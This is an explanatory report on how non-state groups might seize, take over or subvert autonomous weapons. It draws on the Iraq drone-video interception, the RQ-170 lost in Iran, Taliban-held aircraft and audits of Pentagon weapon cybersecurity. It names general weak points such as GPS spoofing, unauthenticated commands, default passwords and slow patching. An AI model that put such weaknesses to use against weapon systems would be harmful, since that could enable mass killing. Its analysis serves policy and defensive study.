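# Capture of autonomous weapons by non-state groups, and whether it makes mass harm easier

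## Autonomous weapons and the systems that command them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have owned simple versions for decades, but governments now want more of them and mean to use them in more places. Part of the attraction is that nobody has to steer each machine to its target, so a small crew can send out many. An army that needs thousands of soldiers to do great harm depends on their cooperation, and some of them may refuse or reveal the plan. Weapons that need only a few people therefore raise the question of what happens if the wrong people control them.

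A terrorist cell, a criminal gang or one person with a grievance could each be a non-state actor, provided they do not act as an organ of a state. They need not build autonomous weapons themselves, because they might steal a state's weapons, send them false orders or tamper with their software. How feasible that is, and whether it would make mass killing easier than it already is, depends first on how such weapons work and where their orders come from.

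### What makes a weapon autonomous

A human operator remotely controls the movements and attacks of the familiar military drone, usually while watching video from its camera. An autonomous weapon has no such operator. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that humans write the target criteria in advance and the machine then attacks whatever fits them. Nobody chooses the particular tank or radar, and the human decisions are made before launch. Anyone hoping to misuse the weapon therefore has a reason to focus on that earlier stage.

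Governments and scholars disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. The US Department of Defense includes any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" ("engage" is the military word for attack). In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view, because the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch hold much the same one, but they object that it is very broad. It covers anti-radar missiles, missile interceptors, landmines and, read literally, attack dogs. In 2026 a UN expert group agreed on similar wording for lethal weapons, meaning those capable of attacking in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood consider this too broad as well, because falling debris from a weapon built only to hit objects can kill people.

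In 2017 the British defence ministry used a narrow definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It then stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry shaped the definition to allow this statement. The broad definition is more useful for questions of capture, because what matters to a thief is whether a weapon will attack without human approval.

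### In, on and out of the loop

Scharre separates three kinds of human control, according to what the operator can still do once the machine has started.

- **In the loop** (semi-autonomous). The machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a human to approve the next one. Scharre's example is HARM, an American missile that homes in on a radar that a person has already decided to attack.
- **On the loop** (supervised). The machine carries on unless a human steps in to halt it. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from incoming missiles, fits this description when its crew leaves it in automatic mode and watches. ARI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists it in a 2026 paper among weapons that can fire without a human pulling the trigger on each shot.
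- **Out of the loop** (fully autonomous). The operator cannot watch and intervene in time. Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over a wide area, searches for radars and dives on one that it finds.

The labels describe the operator's position, not the machine's intelligence, so even a household thermostat is fully autonomous in Scharre's sense while its owner is out.

Supervision is the hardest of these to judge from outside. Scharre compares it to a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake. An attentive person in a slow car can use them well, but a distracted person in fast, dense traffic has only the illusion of control. ARI argues that supervision of weapons fails in the same way, because operators come to trust the machine and have too little time to doubt it. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human to decide before a lethal attack, with exceptions for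 urgent defence.

Human supervision matters for capture as well as for accidents. A person watching a weapon may notice that someone else has taken control of it, and may limit what Scharre calls its damage potential, the harm it could do before a human can correct it. But supervising a weapon from a distance requires a radio link, which an attacker can also use to break into the weapon's systems.

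### The chain behind the weapon

An autonomous weapon has a vehicle, which may be an aircraft, a boat or a ground robot, and an explosive that is the last part of a long chain. The vehicle's sensors (cameras, radar, a satellite-navigation receiver) feed an onboard computer, and software on that computer determines the route and the target. In older systems such as Patriot, the American air-defence system, the software consists of fixed rules, and engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. Newer weapons use a model, a program that acquires its behaviour through training on large numbers of examples, such as images of vehicles, rather than from written rules. ARI warns that a model can give confident wrong answers when conditions differ from those in its training data. An inspector also cannot simply read through a model to see whether someone has altered what it will attack.

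The radio link connects the vehicle to a control station, where operators plan missions, receive video and send commands. A force with many vehicles also needs fleet software to assign tasks and track each machine, which allows a few people to direct many weapons. Defense Security Monitor, a trade blog, reported in January 2025 on a Swedish program, developed by the arms maker Saab, that lets soldiers control up to 100 uncrewed aircraft.

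All of this code changes after delivery, as developers send out updates to fix faults, add targets or cope with new enemy tactics. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes how badly this fits military institutions, which write rules for a piece of hardware, buy it and maintain it. An update a week after that can significantly expand what the same hardware does.

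The suppliers are the last link in the chain, and many of them sell mainly to civilians. One example is the Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia. Nvidia did not design it for weapons, as Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) notes, but it runs image-recognition software well on little power. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that it is available there through resale markets. An armed force may therefore depend on parts whose makers never agreed to supply it and owe it no support. Outsiders can interfere with every link in the chain, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has listed the resulting cyber weaknesses.

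### Authentication, encryption, spoofing and jamming

Authentication is how a machine checks that a command or update comes from someone entitled to give it. It usually depends on a secret key, a long number that the rightful sender uses to mark each message, so that the machine can reject any message whose mark is wrong or missing. Encryption scrambles a message or stored file so that only someone with the right key can read it. A weapon needs both. A drone that encrypts its video but does not authenticate its commands will still accept commands from unauthorized people.

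Spoofing means sending false signals that a machine accepts as real. False satellite-navigation signals, for example, can make a drone miscalculate its position. Jamming drowns out a signal so that the machine cannot receive it. Scharre also describes a technique related to spoofing that he calls behavioural hacking, in which an enemy studies a machine's predictable reactions and uses them to trick it, without breaking into anything.

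Jamming accounts for much of the demand for autonomy. A remotely controlled drone may be useless if it loses its link, whereas an autonomous one can finish its mission. ARI regards this as the strongest military argument for taking humans out of the loop. A weapon that flies without a link gives an intruder no link to attack during the flight, but it also leaves the owner unable to recall the weapon or correct any tampering done before launch.

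### What is in use in late 2026

Both sides in the war in Ukraine widely use machine vision, but a human operator picks the target and the software only locks onto it for the last stretch of the flight, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the independent Russian news outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation. Two reported incidents involved more autonomy.

The earlier one became public only in June 2026. Ukrainian forces reportedly tested a swarm of ten drones around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. In what the report called "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer with an obvious interest in showing what such machines can do, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed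 it. That is too little evidence to treat the event as established, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) does in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, which puts the dead at two or more. Ukraine officially says it fields no weapons able to select and attack targets without human involvement. But its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that its forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, though Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

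Physical evidence supports the second case. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had steered them. According to Meduza, the Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. None of the about six drones in the group that included the fatal one transmitted radio signals. Each of the wrecked drones that Ukrainian officials showed to reporters contained a Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could view the stored terrain images it used to stay on course. They also examined its code, which they said showed what kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. By their account, an operator sends the drone towards a place such as a petrol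 station, and the software selects the exact object to hit, such as propane tanks, on the approach.

This account comes from one side in a war. The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people; its reporters photographed modules from two other drones. A missing antenna rules out radio control, but a much simpler drone that flies to preset coordinates could also lack one, so the claim that AI selected the target depends mainly on the experts' interpretation of the code. Even if they interpreted it correctly, the software may not have selected the victims. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians sheltering there.

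Some of the drones failed to explode and came down largely intact. Because their computers were unencrypted, whoever reached them first, in this case the Ukrainian state, could study their maps and target software.

American plans are much larger, although much of the money has only been requested. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field vast numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. By May 2026 a Defense Security Monitor headline referred to a "$54 billion bet on autonomous warfare". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command, which is meant to bring military drone operations together. Two weeks later he asked for $50 billion to scale up autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio,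 2026).

Hegseth wanted that sum through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported in late November that Chris Coons, the leading Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress had run out of time for it. The Senate committee's draft bill would provide far less. According to *Defense, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, it would give $6.2 billion to drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG, the Pentagon's working group on autonomous systems. The $6.2 billion is just over half of one percent of a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion, although other programmes may pay for autonomy under other headings. In early December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) still described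 the command as a proposal.

### Terrorists, hackers and the open letters

Fears that such weapons would reach the wrong hands predate the events in Ukraine. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The signatories argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, these need no rare materials and would be cheap to make. They expected the weapons to be mass-produced, then sold on the black market, and then bought by terrorists.

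In 2015, two hackers showed that they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. Scharre cited the demonstration the following year, when he warned of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of autonomous weapons attack their own side because of hacking, enemy trickery or malfunction.

In August 2017, a second open letter from about a hundred AI specialists and heads of technology companies, including Elon Musk, warned the United Nations about both weapons that terrorists might use against civilians and weapons that hackers might redirect. Wolfgang Rudischhauser, vice president of Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS), responded to the alarm that autumn in the BAKS paper *Autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons systems* (2017). He considered full autonomy "more a vision than a reality" and drone swarms out of proportion to what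 terrorists need. He argued that ordinary drones, which the jihadist group ISIL was already using, were the more concrete threat, and he expected knives, guns and trucks to remain the main means of attack for the time being. However, he thought the hijacking of commercial delivery drones was becoming more realistic and asked how manufacturers could secure autonomous vehicles against abuse.

His remark about full autonomy is out of date. But neither incident in Ukraine is evidence against his separate judgement that terrorists have little use for sophisticated weapons, because the reported users in both were state armed forces.

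Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. One of the guiding principles that states accepted there in 2019 is that they should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring such weapons. Most of the debate has been about other issues, chiefly how much human control the law requires and whether the world needs a new treaty. Small Wars Journal reports that a growing number of states want to negotiate one, while the United States, China and Russia tend to resist binding rules.

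Just before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued that new rules are needed to ensure accountability, because if no human chose the final target, prosecutors will struggle to show that anyone intended the deaths. Capture would make that problem worse. A drone that flies without a link may leave no operator logs or video, according to Small Wars Journal, so investigators might be unable to tell whether its owner or an intruder had set its targets.

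## What counts as capturing a weapon

Capturing a weapon means gaining control over what it does. News reports use the word more loosely. They may call a drone captured when it is in pieces in an enemy's workshop, or hacked when someone has only watched its video. The outsider can't aim the drone in either case. A group that wants to kill people with an army's drones must be able to aim them, so counting every theft and leak as a capture would make the danger look better documented than it is.

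### Seizure, takeover and subversion

Seizure is capture by physical possession. It can last for years, which gives the captor time to study and repair the weapon. An owner who keeps proper inventories will notice the loss. Possession counts as capture only if the new holder can also launch the weapon, give it targets and keep it in working order, so a stolen drone that the thief cannot start does not count, though it can supply spare parts.

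Takeover means issuing commands that the weapon accepts as its owner's. The captor can be far away and needs no storage, transport or launch site. The captor keeps control only while the access lasts, and the owner may end it by changing the keys, cutting the link or shooting the weapon down. A pilot steering a single aircraft would probably notice at once that it had stopped responding, but a few people supervising a large autonomous fleet might not find out until after an attack.

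Subversion means altering a weapon's software, data or target criteria so that it serves someone else while its owner still appears to be in charge. The owner continues to pay for, maintain and launch the weapon. The captor has cruder control, because they must decide in advance what the weapon will do and then wait for the owner to use it. That control lasts until someone finds the alteration.

Even when a subverted weapon attacks the wrong people, its owner may not realize that someone has tampered with it. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for UNIDIR, Vignard imagines an enemy turning an autonomous weapon against civilians or the force that deployed it. The owner might have to ground every weapon of that type while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or enemy interference. Vignard adds that machine learning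 systems sometimes behave unexpectedly even when they are working well. Operators who get used to this are less likely to recognize unexpected behavior as a sign that something is wrong.

One of the three routes can lead to another. For example, an intruder who takes over a drone in flight and lands it on friendly ground has also physically seized it.

### Degrees of control

Outsiders can interfere with a weapon in many ways that fall short of capture. The table arranges them by how much control they give.

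| Degree | What the outsider can do | Is it capture? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | See what the weapon's sensors see, or track its movements | No |
| Disabling | Stop it from working, for example by jamming or by making it crash | No |
| Misdirecting | Send it somewhere its owner did not intend | Only if the outsider chooses the place or the target |
| Commanding | Give it orders for as long as access lasts | Yes |
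| Reusing | Launch it again and again against targets of the outsider's choosing | Yes |

Misdirection is hard to classify. Someone who spoofs a drone's navigation so that it drifts off course and comes down in a field has only disabled it. If the same person can choose which building it hits, they have captured it for that one flight. This method is closest to subversion, because the attacker controls the drone through false data while the owner still appears to be in charge. Investigators may be unable to tell from the wreck whether the drone was disabled or captured.

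Jamming may not even disable an autonomous weapon, since it can finish its mission without a link.

The ranking measures control rather than harm. Militants who watch a video feed may use it to prepare an ambush that kills more people than a stolen drone would.

Armed groups also get advanced weapons without capturing them. *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has used Iranian-made military drones since 2004. Iran wanted Hezbollah to have them, so Hezbollah did not capture them. The paper's main remedy is export controls on autonomous weapons, which might restrain a willing supplier but would not prevent theft or hacking. Building a drone, or converting one bought in a shop, is not capture either, because the group does not have to defeat an owner's defences.

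Salvage is easy to confuse with capture. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations* (Siboni and Tsipsis, 2025) says that Hezbollah has dismantled captured Israeli drones to learn how their components work. That may help it build better drones or bring down more Israeli ones, but it does not give Hezbollah control of any drone that Israel still flies, unless a dismantled drone also reveals a secret that other drones share.

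### The drone video in Iraq, 2009

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been watching live video from American Predator drones. According to the article, whose opening Small Wars Journal reproduced, Iranian-backed fighters had used cheap commercial software to pick up an unprotected communications link. Predators could also carry missiles, which made the news more alarming.

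The militants had intercepted the downlink from the drones, as De Luce (2009) reported for the news agency AFP. A downlink carries pictures from the aircraft to the ground. A senior defence official said there was no evidence that the militants had taken control of the aircraft or jammed their signals, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. The Pentagon had an obvious interest in saying so, but the statement is credible because reading a downlink gives nobody a way to send orders to the aircraft.

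The militants were therefore only watching, which is the lowest degree of control. The video still had some military value because it could show them which buildings and roads the Americans were interested in. Another AFP report, *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009), adds that the weakness would also have let them monitor and track the drones.

The military did not discover the interception until December 2008, when it captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held files of drone video, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. The crews had no sign of it, because a drone flies the same way when someone else is watching its video. Their superiors had less excuse for missing it, since senior officers had reportedly dismissed the risk in 2004.

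*Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a post on the website of Columbia University's computer science department, suggests that a combination of ordinary problems probably left Predator video unencrypted. Encrypting video was difficult when engineers designed the Predator, it cost money, and it required getting the right secret keys to everyone entitled to watch. By the time the story broke, the Pentagon was saying that the issue was old and had been dealt with.

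### The American drone in Iran, 2011

Two years later Iranian television showed an RQ-170, one of the most sophisticated American spy drones, apparently intact. The aircraft was for reconnaissance, and the captor was a state with its own electronic warfare unit. So the case shows at most what a capable government could do, and even that is disputed.

Some early reports from Iran suggested that its forces had shot the drone down. Fars, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guard, later quoted a military official who said the electronic warfare unit had taken control of it (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan*, 2011).

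The American account had problems too. Pentagon spokesmen said that operators had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan and that nothing indicated hostile activity. The military was treating the loss as a malfunction, according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011). But CBS News' *U.S. official* cited sources who said the drone had been on an intelligence mission deep inside Iran. The same report said that American officials rejected both Iranian claims but could not explain how the aircraft had landed with no visible sign of a crash. Banners hid its underside, and some US officials later said that it had broken up on landing and that Iran had reassembled it for display.

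Officials had one technical argument for a malfunction. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the drone was programmed to fly home if it lost its data link, so cutting the link should not have brought it down in Iran. This is a good reason to doubt simple jamming but a weaker reason to doubt spoofing, because a drone given a false position could try to fly home and end up somewhere else. A navigation fault could have had the same result.

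The public evidence does not settle which account is true. If Iran's later account is true, it took over the drone, or at least misdirected it to a place Iran chose, for part of a single flight. If the American account is true, Iran picked up a drone that the United States had lost. Both accounts end with Iran holding the drone, and neither includes Iran flying it again. Iran said it would extract the drone's data and reverse engineer its systems, but any copy would be an aircraft Iran had built rather than captured. Joseph Cirincione, a weapons expert, told CBS News that duplicating the performance of the parts would be very hard.

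CBS News reported that once the drone was on the ground, US officials considered a mission to recover or destroy it but concluded that they had no workable option.

### The equipment left in Afghanistan, 2021

The Taliban are a much larger case, and nobody disputes that they took possession of the weapons. They were an armed insurgent movement when the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, and they acquired its arsenal within days. The US Defense Department valued the American equipment left with Afghan forces at about $7.1 billion, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of SIGAR, the former US watchdog for spending on Afghan reconstruction. Two weeks before the takeover, the Afghan Air Force had 162 American-supplied aircraft, 131 of them usable.

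Those figures exclude American units' weapons. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that those units had removed or destroyed nearly everything they used themselves. A defence official described what remained as "not state-of-the-art stuff". SIGAR could not inspect any of it afterwards, so nobody outside Afghanistan knows exactly how much the Taliban got or how much of it worked.

Taking possession of rifles and trucks was enough to capture them, because they needed no passwords and the Taliban's fighters already knew how to use them. SIGAR concluded that the American-funded weapons, vehicles and bases "formed the core of the Taliban security apparatus".

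The aircraft were harder to use. SIGAR had warned in January 2021 that even the Afghan Air Force could not maintain them without American contractors, according to PBS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* attributes this to what SIGAR called "mirror imaging", in which the United States taught Afghans to fight as Americans do, with massive air support that they could not sustain alone. Some of the aircraft were also deliberately disabled during the evacuation from Kabul, NewsNation reported. In September 2022 a Black Hawk helicopter crashed in Kabul on what the Taliban called a training flight, killing three crew members, according to DW's *Taliban Black Hawk down in Kabul* (2022).

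Yet the Taliban got some of them flying. They claim to have repaired about half of the aircraft damaged in the last days of the withdrawal, and about 4,300 people from the old air force joined them, according to an American inspector general's report described in Everstine's *Taliban Trying To Grow Nascent Air Force, Repair Aircraft Left Behind*. Independent evidence suggests they had less success. Lucas Mueller, a researcher who identifies individual helicopters by their serial numbers, estimated that six to eight Black Hawks were in use by May 2025, according to *The Taliban have managed to restore some of the UH-60A Black Hawks*, from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi. The Afghan inventory had listed 36 at the start of 2021. The Americans had disabled some of the helicopters now flying, so the damage delayed their reuse but did not prevent it.

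This is capture in the fullest sense, because the Taliban decide where these machines go and have kept some of them running for years. But it is poor evidence about small groups, because the Taliban had a country, airfields, time and thousands of trained recruits. A cell of ten people who found a Black Hawk in a hangar would have been unable to fly it. An autonomous weapon needs no pilot, but it may need software, keys and updates that a helicopter from this fleet did not, so whether it would be easier for a small group to use depends on the weapon.

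Seized weapons are also hard to track from a distance once their owner has left. In June 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began winding down its work tracking how the Taliban and extremist groups use this equipment, and it has since stopped, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Enduring Sentinel and Other U.S. Government Activities Related to Afghanistan* (2026), a report to Congress on the remaining American mission. Bombing can put captured weapons out of use, though more crudely than switching them off. In early 2026, Pakistani airstrikes hit Afghan bases and destroyed military equipment, some of it suspected to be of American origin, according to the Lead Inspector General's next report.

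### A weapon that accepts no commands after launch

None of these cases involved an autonomous weapon, so two hypothetical ones help test the definition. In the first, an army fields a drone with no radio receiver. Its crew loads a map and a target description, launches the drone and has no further contact with it. The Molniya drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 come close to this, if the Ukrainian investigators are right about them.

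Nobody can take over such a drone by radio in flight, but someone could change its target description while it sits in a depot. If that intruder's decision determines the attack, it makes more sense to say the intruder has captured the weapon, even though the decision came weeks earlier and nobody can now reverse it. The intruder has no more control after launch than anyone else, but if control meant being able to change a weapon's course at every moment, nobody would control this drone, including the army that launched it and the people who built it.

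Someone who steals a munition programmed to dive on radars, such as Harpy, can choose where and when to release it. Unless the thief can also rewrite its target criteria, it will still search for radars and be of little use for attacking a crowd.

This drone has no communications link, so once it is in the air its owner cannot trigger the safe shutdown that Vignard asks about for weapons with limited communications. The defence therefore has to come before launch, through guards at the depot, checks on each update and a last inspection of the target data. False signals remain a danger because the drone still has sensors.

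### An operator who turns a fleet to private ends

Suppose an officer whose job is to command a fleet of armed drones sends them against personal enemies. The officer logs in with a valid password, and every order is authentic. No outsider is involved, and no software has changed.

An officer who uses the drones under their command for an attack the owner did not authorize counts as capturing them, because the officer had permission only to carry out the owner's decisions. The case also fits the definition of takeover exactly, since the drones accept the commands as their owner's. It could arguably be called abuse of office instead, because the officer could already command the drones and seems to have gained no new ability. An officer who carries out a government's unlawful order may be committing a crime but has not captured the weapons, because the state is still deciding what they do.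 During a coup, this distinction is less clear because the two sides disagree about who the owner is.

Whether capture includes misuse by insiders affects what a defender spends money on. Authentication shows who sent an order but not why, so it can't stop a disloyal operator who has valid access. An army that counts only outside intrusion as capture could encrypt every link, authenticate every command and wrongly believe it had solved the problem. To guard against disloyal operators, it also needs organisational checks, such as requiring a second person's approval, and a way to withdraw access quickly.

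Military personnel have defected or fled with aircraft before. According to Militarnyi, one of the Black Hawks at Kandahar was still airworthy because a pilot had defected with it before the city fell. SIGAR quoted a South Vietnamese officer who, as his country collapsed, commandeered a working helicopter and flew as many of his men as he could to a neighbouring country. Each man took only one helicopter, because every helicopter needs a pilot. A disloyal operator of swarm software like Saab's might take many drones at once without recruiting a pilot for each.

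## Where the security weaknesses lie

A disloyal operator needs only a password, but an outsider who wants to take over or subvert a weapon has to find a weakness somewhere in the chain from the companies that supply its parts to the signals it receives in flight. Some weaknesses would only let the outsider spoil a mission, while others might let them choose the target.

In 2017, Vignard divided the security weaknesses of autonomous weapons into those they share with conventional weapons and those that are unique to autonomous weapons or especially serious in them. Any modern weapon can have flawed software, a poorly protected radio link or parts from a civilian supplier who never planned for an enemy attack. With autonomous weapons, owners who have lost contact with a weapon also cannot tell whether someone has tampered with it, and its designers may be unable to explain why its model made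 a particular decision. The shared weaknesses have a long public record because the Pentagon has tested conventional weapons for them for more than a decade. The public evidence on weaknesses particular to autonomy is mostly laboratory work and reasoning.

### Radio links and navigation signals

Outsiders can watch a weapon's video feed if its radio link is not encrypted, as militants in Iraq did, and they can take over the weapon if the link does not authenticate commands. Neither protection stops jamming, which requires no key but does not let the attacker aim the weapon.

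Satellite navigation is another weakness because a drone may depend on it even without a link to an operator. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof that they came from a satellite, so a receiver has no direct way to reject a good imitation.

In June 2012 a University of Texas team led by the engineer Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals to a small civilian helicopter drone from several hundred metres away. The Department of Homeland Security had invited the team to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico for the test. The signals made the hovering drone's autopilot calculate that it was climbing, so it descended to correct the error, and a safety pilot had to take manual control to prevent a crash. The team did this without breaking into the drone's software or sending it any commands.

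The researchers later described the control they had achieved as rudimentary. They had pushed one aircraft downwards, which is much easier than guiding it onto a chosen building. They also had permission, a cooperative owner and a target that used only civilian signals. Military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals that an outsider cannot easily forge. The test took place about six months after Iran displayed the American RQ-170. It made spoofing a more believable explanation for the loss of that aircraft, but did not show that spoofing had caused it.

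Some autonomous weapons would be harder to mislead with false satellite signals. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia reportedly stayed on course by comparing the ground with stored images, so such signals might have had little effect on them.

### Onboard software and updates

Onboard software determines where a weapon goes and what it attacks, so altering it could give an intruder more control than exploiting any other weakness. The software needs integrity, meaning assurance that the code on the machine is the code its owner approved. A weapon lacks integrity if it installs updates without checking who sent them, or if it has a flaw that lets outsiders change its code. An intruder who could change the code might rewrite the target criteria, which is subversion. Many flaws only make a program crash. To use any flaw, an intruder must be able to reach it by radio, through a maintenance connection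 or through the update system.

Owners also use updates to repair flaws, but weapons get them slowly. Officials from one weapon programme said they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress. But fully testing a fix could take months, because a change to one part of a complex weapon can disrupt another. Some weapons had to return to particular locations to receive fixes. Because of these delays, armed forces kept using weapons with known flaws.

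Unknown flaws can last even longer. Vignard gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug that went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years in many of the world's computer systems. Weapons deployed for long periods are a particular worry, because an enemy has more time to find a flaw and the owner may have no way to send a fix. This would apply to a sea drone on a patrol of several weeks, but hardly to a small attack drone in flight, which may last half an hour. The small drone may still have spent months in a warehouse with the flaw already present.

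### Control stations and passwords

Control stations and the servers behind them can issue orders to the weapons. They need access control, which limits each user to the data and commands that their job requires, and logs that record what each user did. An intruder who obtains an operator's password can do whatever that operator can, and the intruder's orders will pass authentication. An administrator's password is more useful to an intruder because it may allow changes to the whole system. Neither password is enough to fire a weapon if launching it also requires a physical action or a second person's approval.

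GAO's 2018 review is the best public evidence on how well American weapons protected this part of the chain. GAO read reports of security tests carried out between 2012 and 2017, in which military teams played the attacker against major weapons under development. It also interviewed officials from nine weapon programmes. It withheld the names of the weapons to keep the review unclassified.

Nearly all the major programmes tested in those years had weaknesses serious enough to threaten their missions. Two testers got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software with the default passwords unchanged. Another team could see operators' screens live and manipulate the system. Yet another displayed a message on users' screens instructing them to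 insert two quarters to continue.

Operators rarely noticed when testers broke in. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity easy to spot. When testers forced one system to restart, its operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. The intrusion alarm on another system was always red, so its users had learned to ignore it. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses that an earlier assessment had found.

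The results are old, and engineers could still repair those weapons before delivery. GAO warned that each example came from one weapon and did not apply to all of them. A testing official told GAO that the time needed to guess a password means little, since a determined attacker could spend months on it. GAO's examples involve screens, data and system functions. None describes a tester aiming a weapon at a chosen target, so "full control" in these reports may not amount to capture.

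Some programme officials objected that testers had received more information and access than a real attacker would have. Testers and the National Security Agency replied that real adversaries have more time and money, and that the help made the tests resemble a moderate to advanced threat. This is a good answer for Russia or China, but a weaker one for a gang or terrorist cell, which would have neither the inside information nor a state's resources. Even so, the test teams mostly used fairly simple tools, and one had only 41 hours with the system.

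More recent results look somewhat better. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) judged whether 12 systems could survive enemy action, including hacking. It rated six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years it had rated only 30 percent of systems as survivable. However, twelve is a small sample, and some networks were still off-limits to the testers, as in the tests that GAO reviewed.

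The office also has fewer people to do this work. The defence secretary ordered cuts in May 2025, and the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within about a month, before recovering to 45 by January 2026, according to figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its cyber team went from ten positions to five, then back to nine. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because it merged some entries. GAO found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

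Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO as saying that the cuts limit oversight of traditional large programmes and also of a growing group that skip the usual buying process to deliver quickly. That group may well include drones that the Pentagon wants quickly. With less testing, the office will publish fewer failures even if the weapons are no more secure.

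### The Army's command network

Early versions of newer systems can still lack basic protections, as happened with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a US Army network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract for a prototype, with the data-analysis company Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. Soldiers have used NGC2 to direct live howitzer fire, and its applications now include drone operations, though it is not itself an autonomous weapon.

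On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype of NGC2, a battlefield communication system, signed an internal memo on its security. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, in Breaking Defense, first reported the memo, which Reuters later saw. According to the Reuters article, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and no log tracked what they did. The Army had not assessed the security of outside companies' applications on the network. One had 25 severe flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that needed review. Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because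 of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort and reduce such weaknesses. Collins (2025) reported that the Army had resolved the risks, which it attributed to an earlier version.

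Neither Anduril nor Garciga denied that the early version had the problems. Palantir's reply covers only its own platform, whereas many of the memo's complaints were about the whole network and other companies' applications. Chiulli described missing protections but did not report a break-in. An intruder with one ordinary user's account could have read and misused a great deal of sensitive information, but the published details do not show that the intruder could have fired any weapon.

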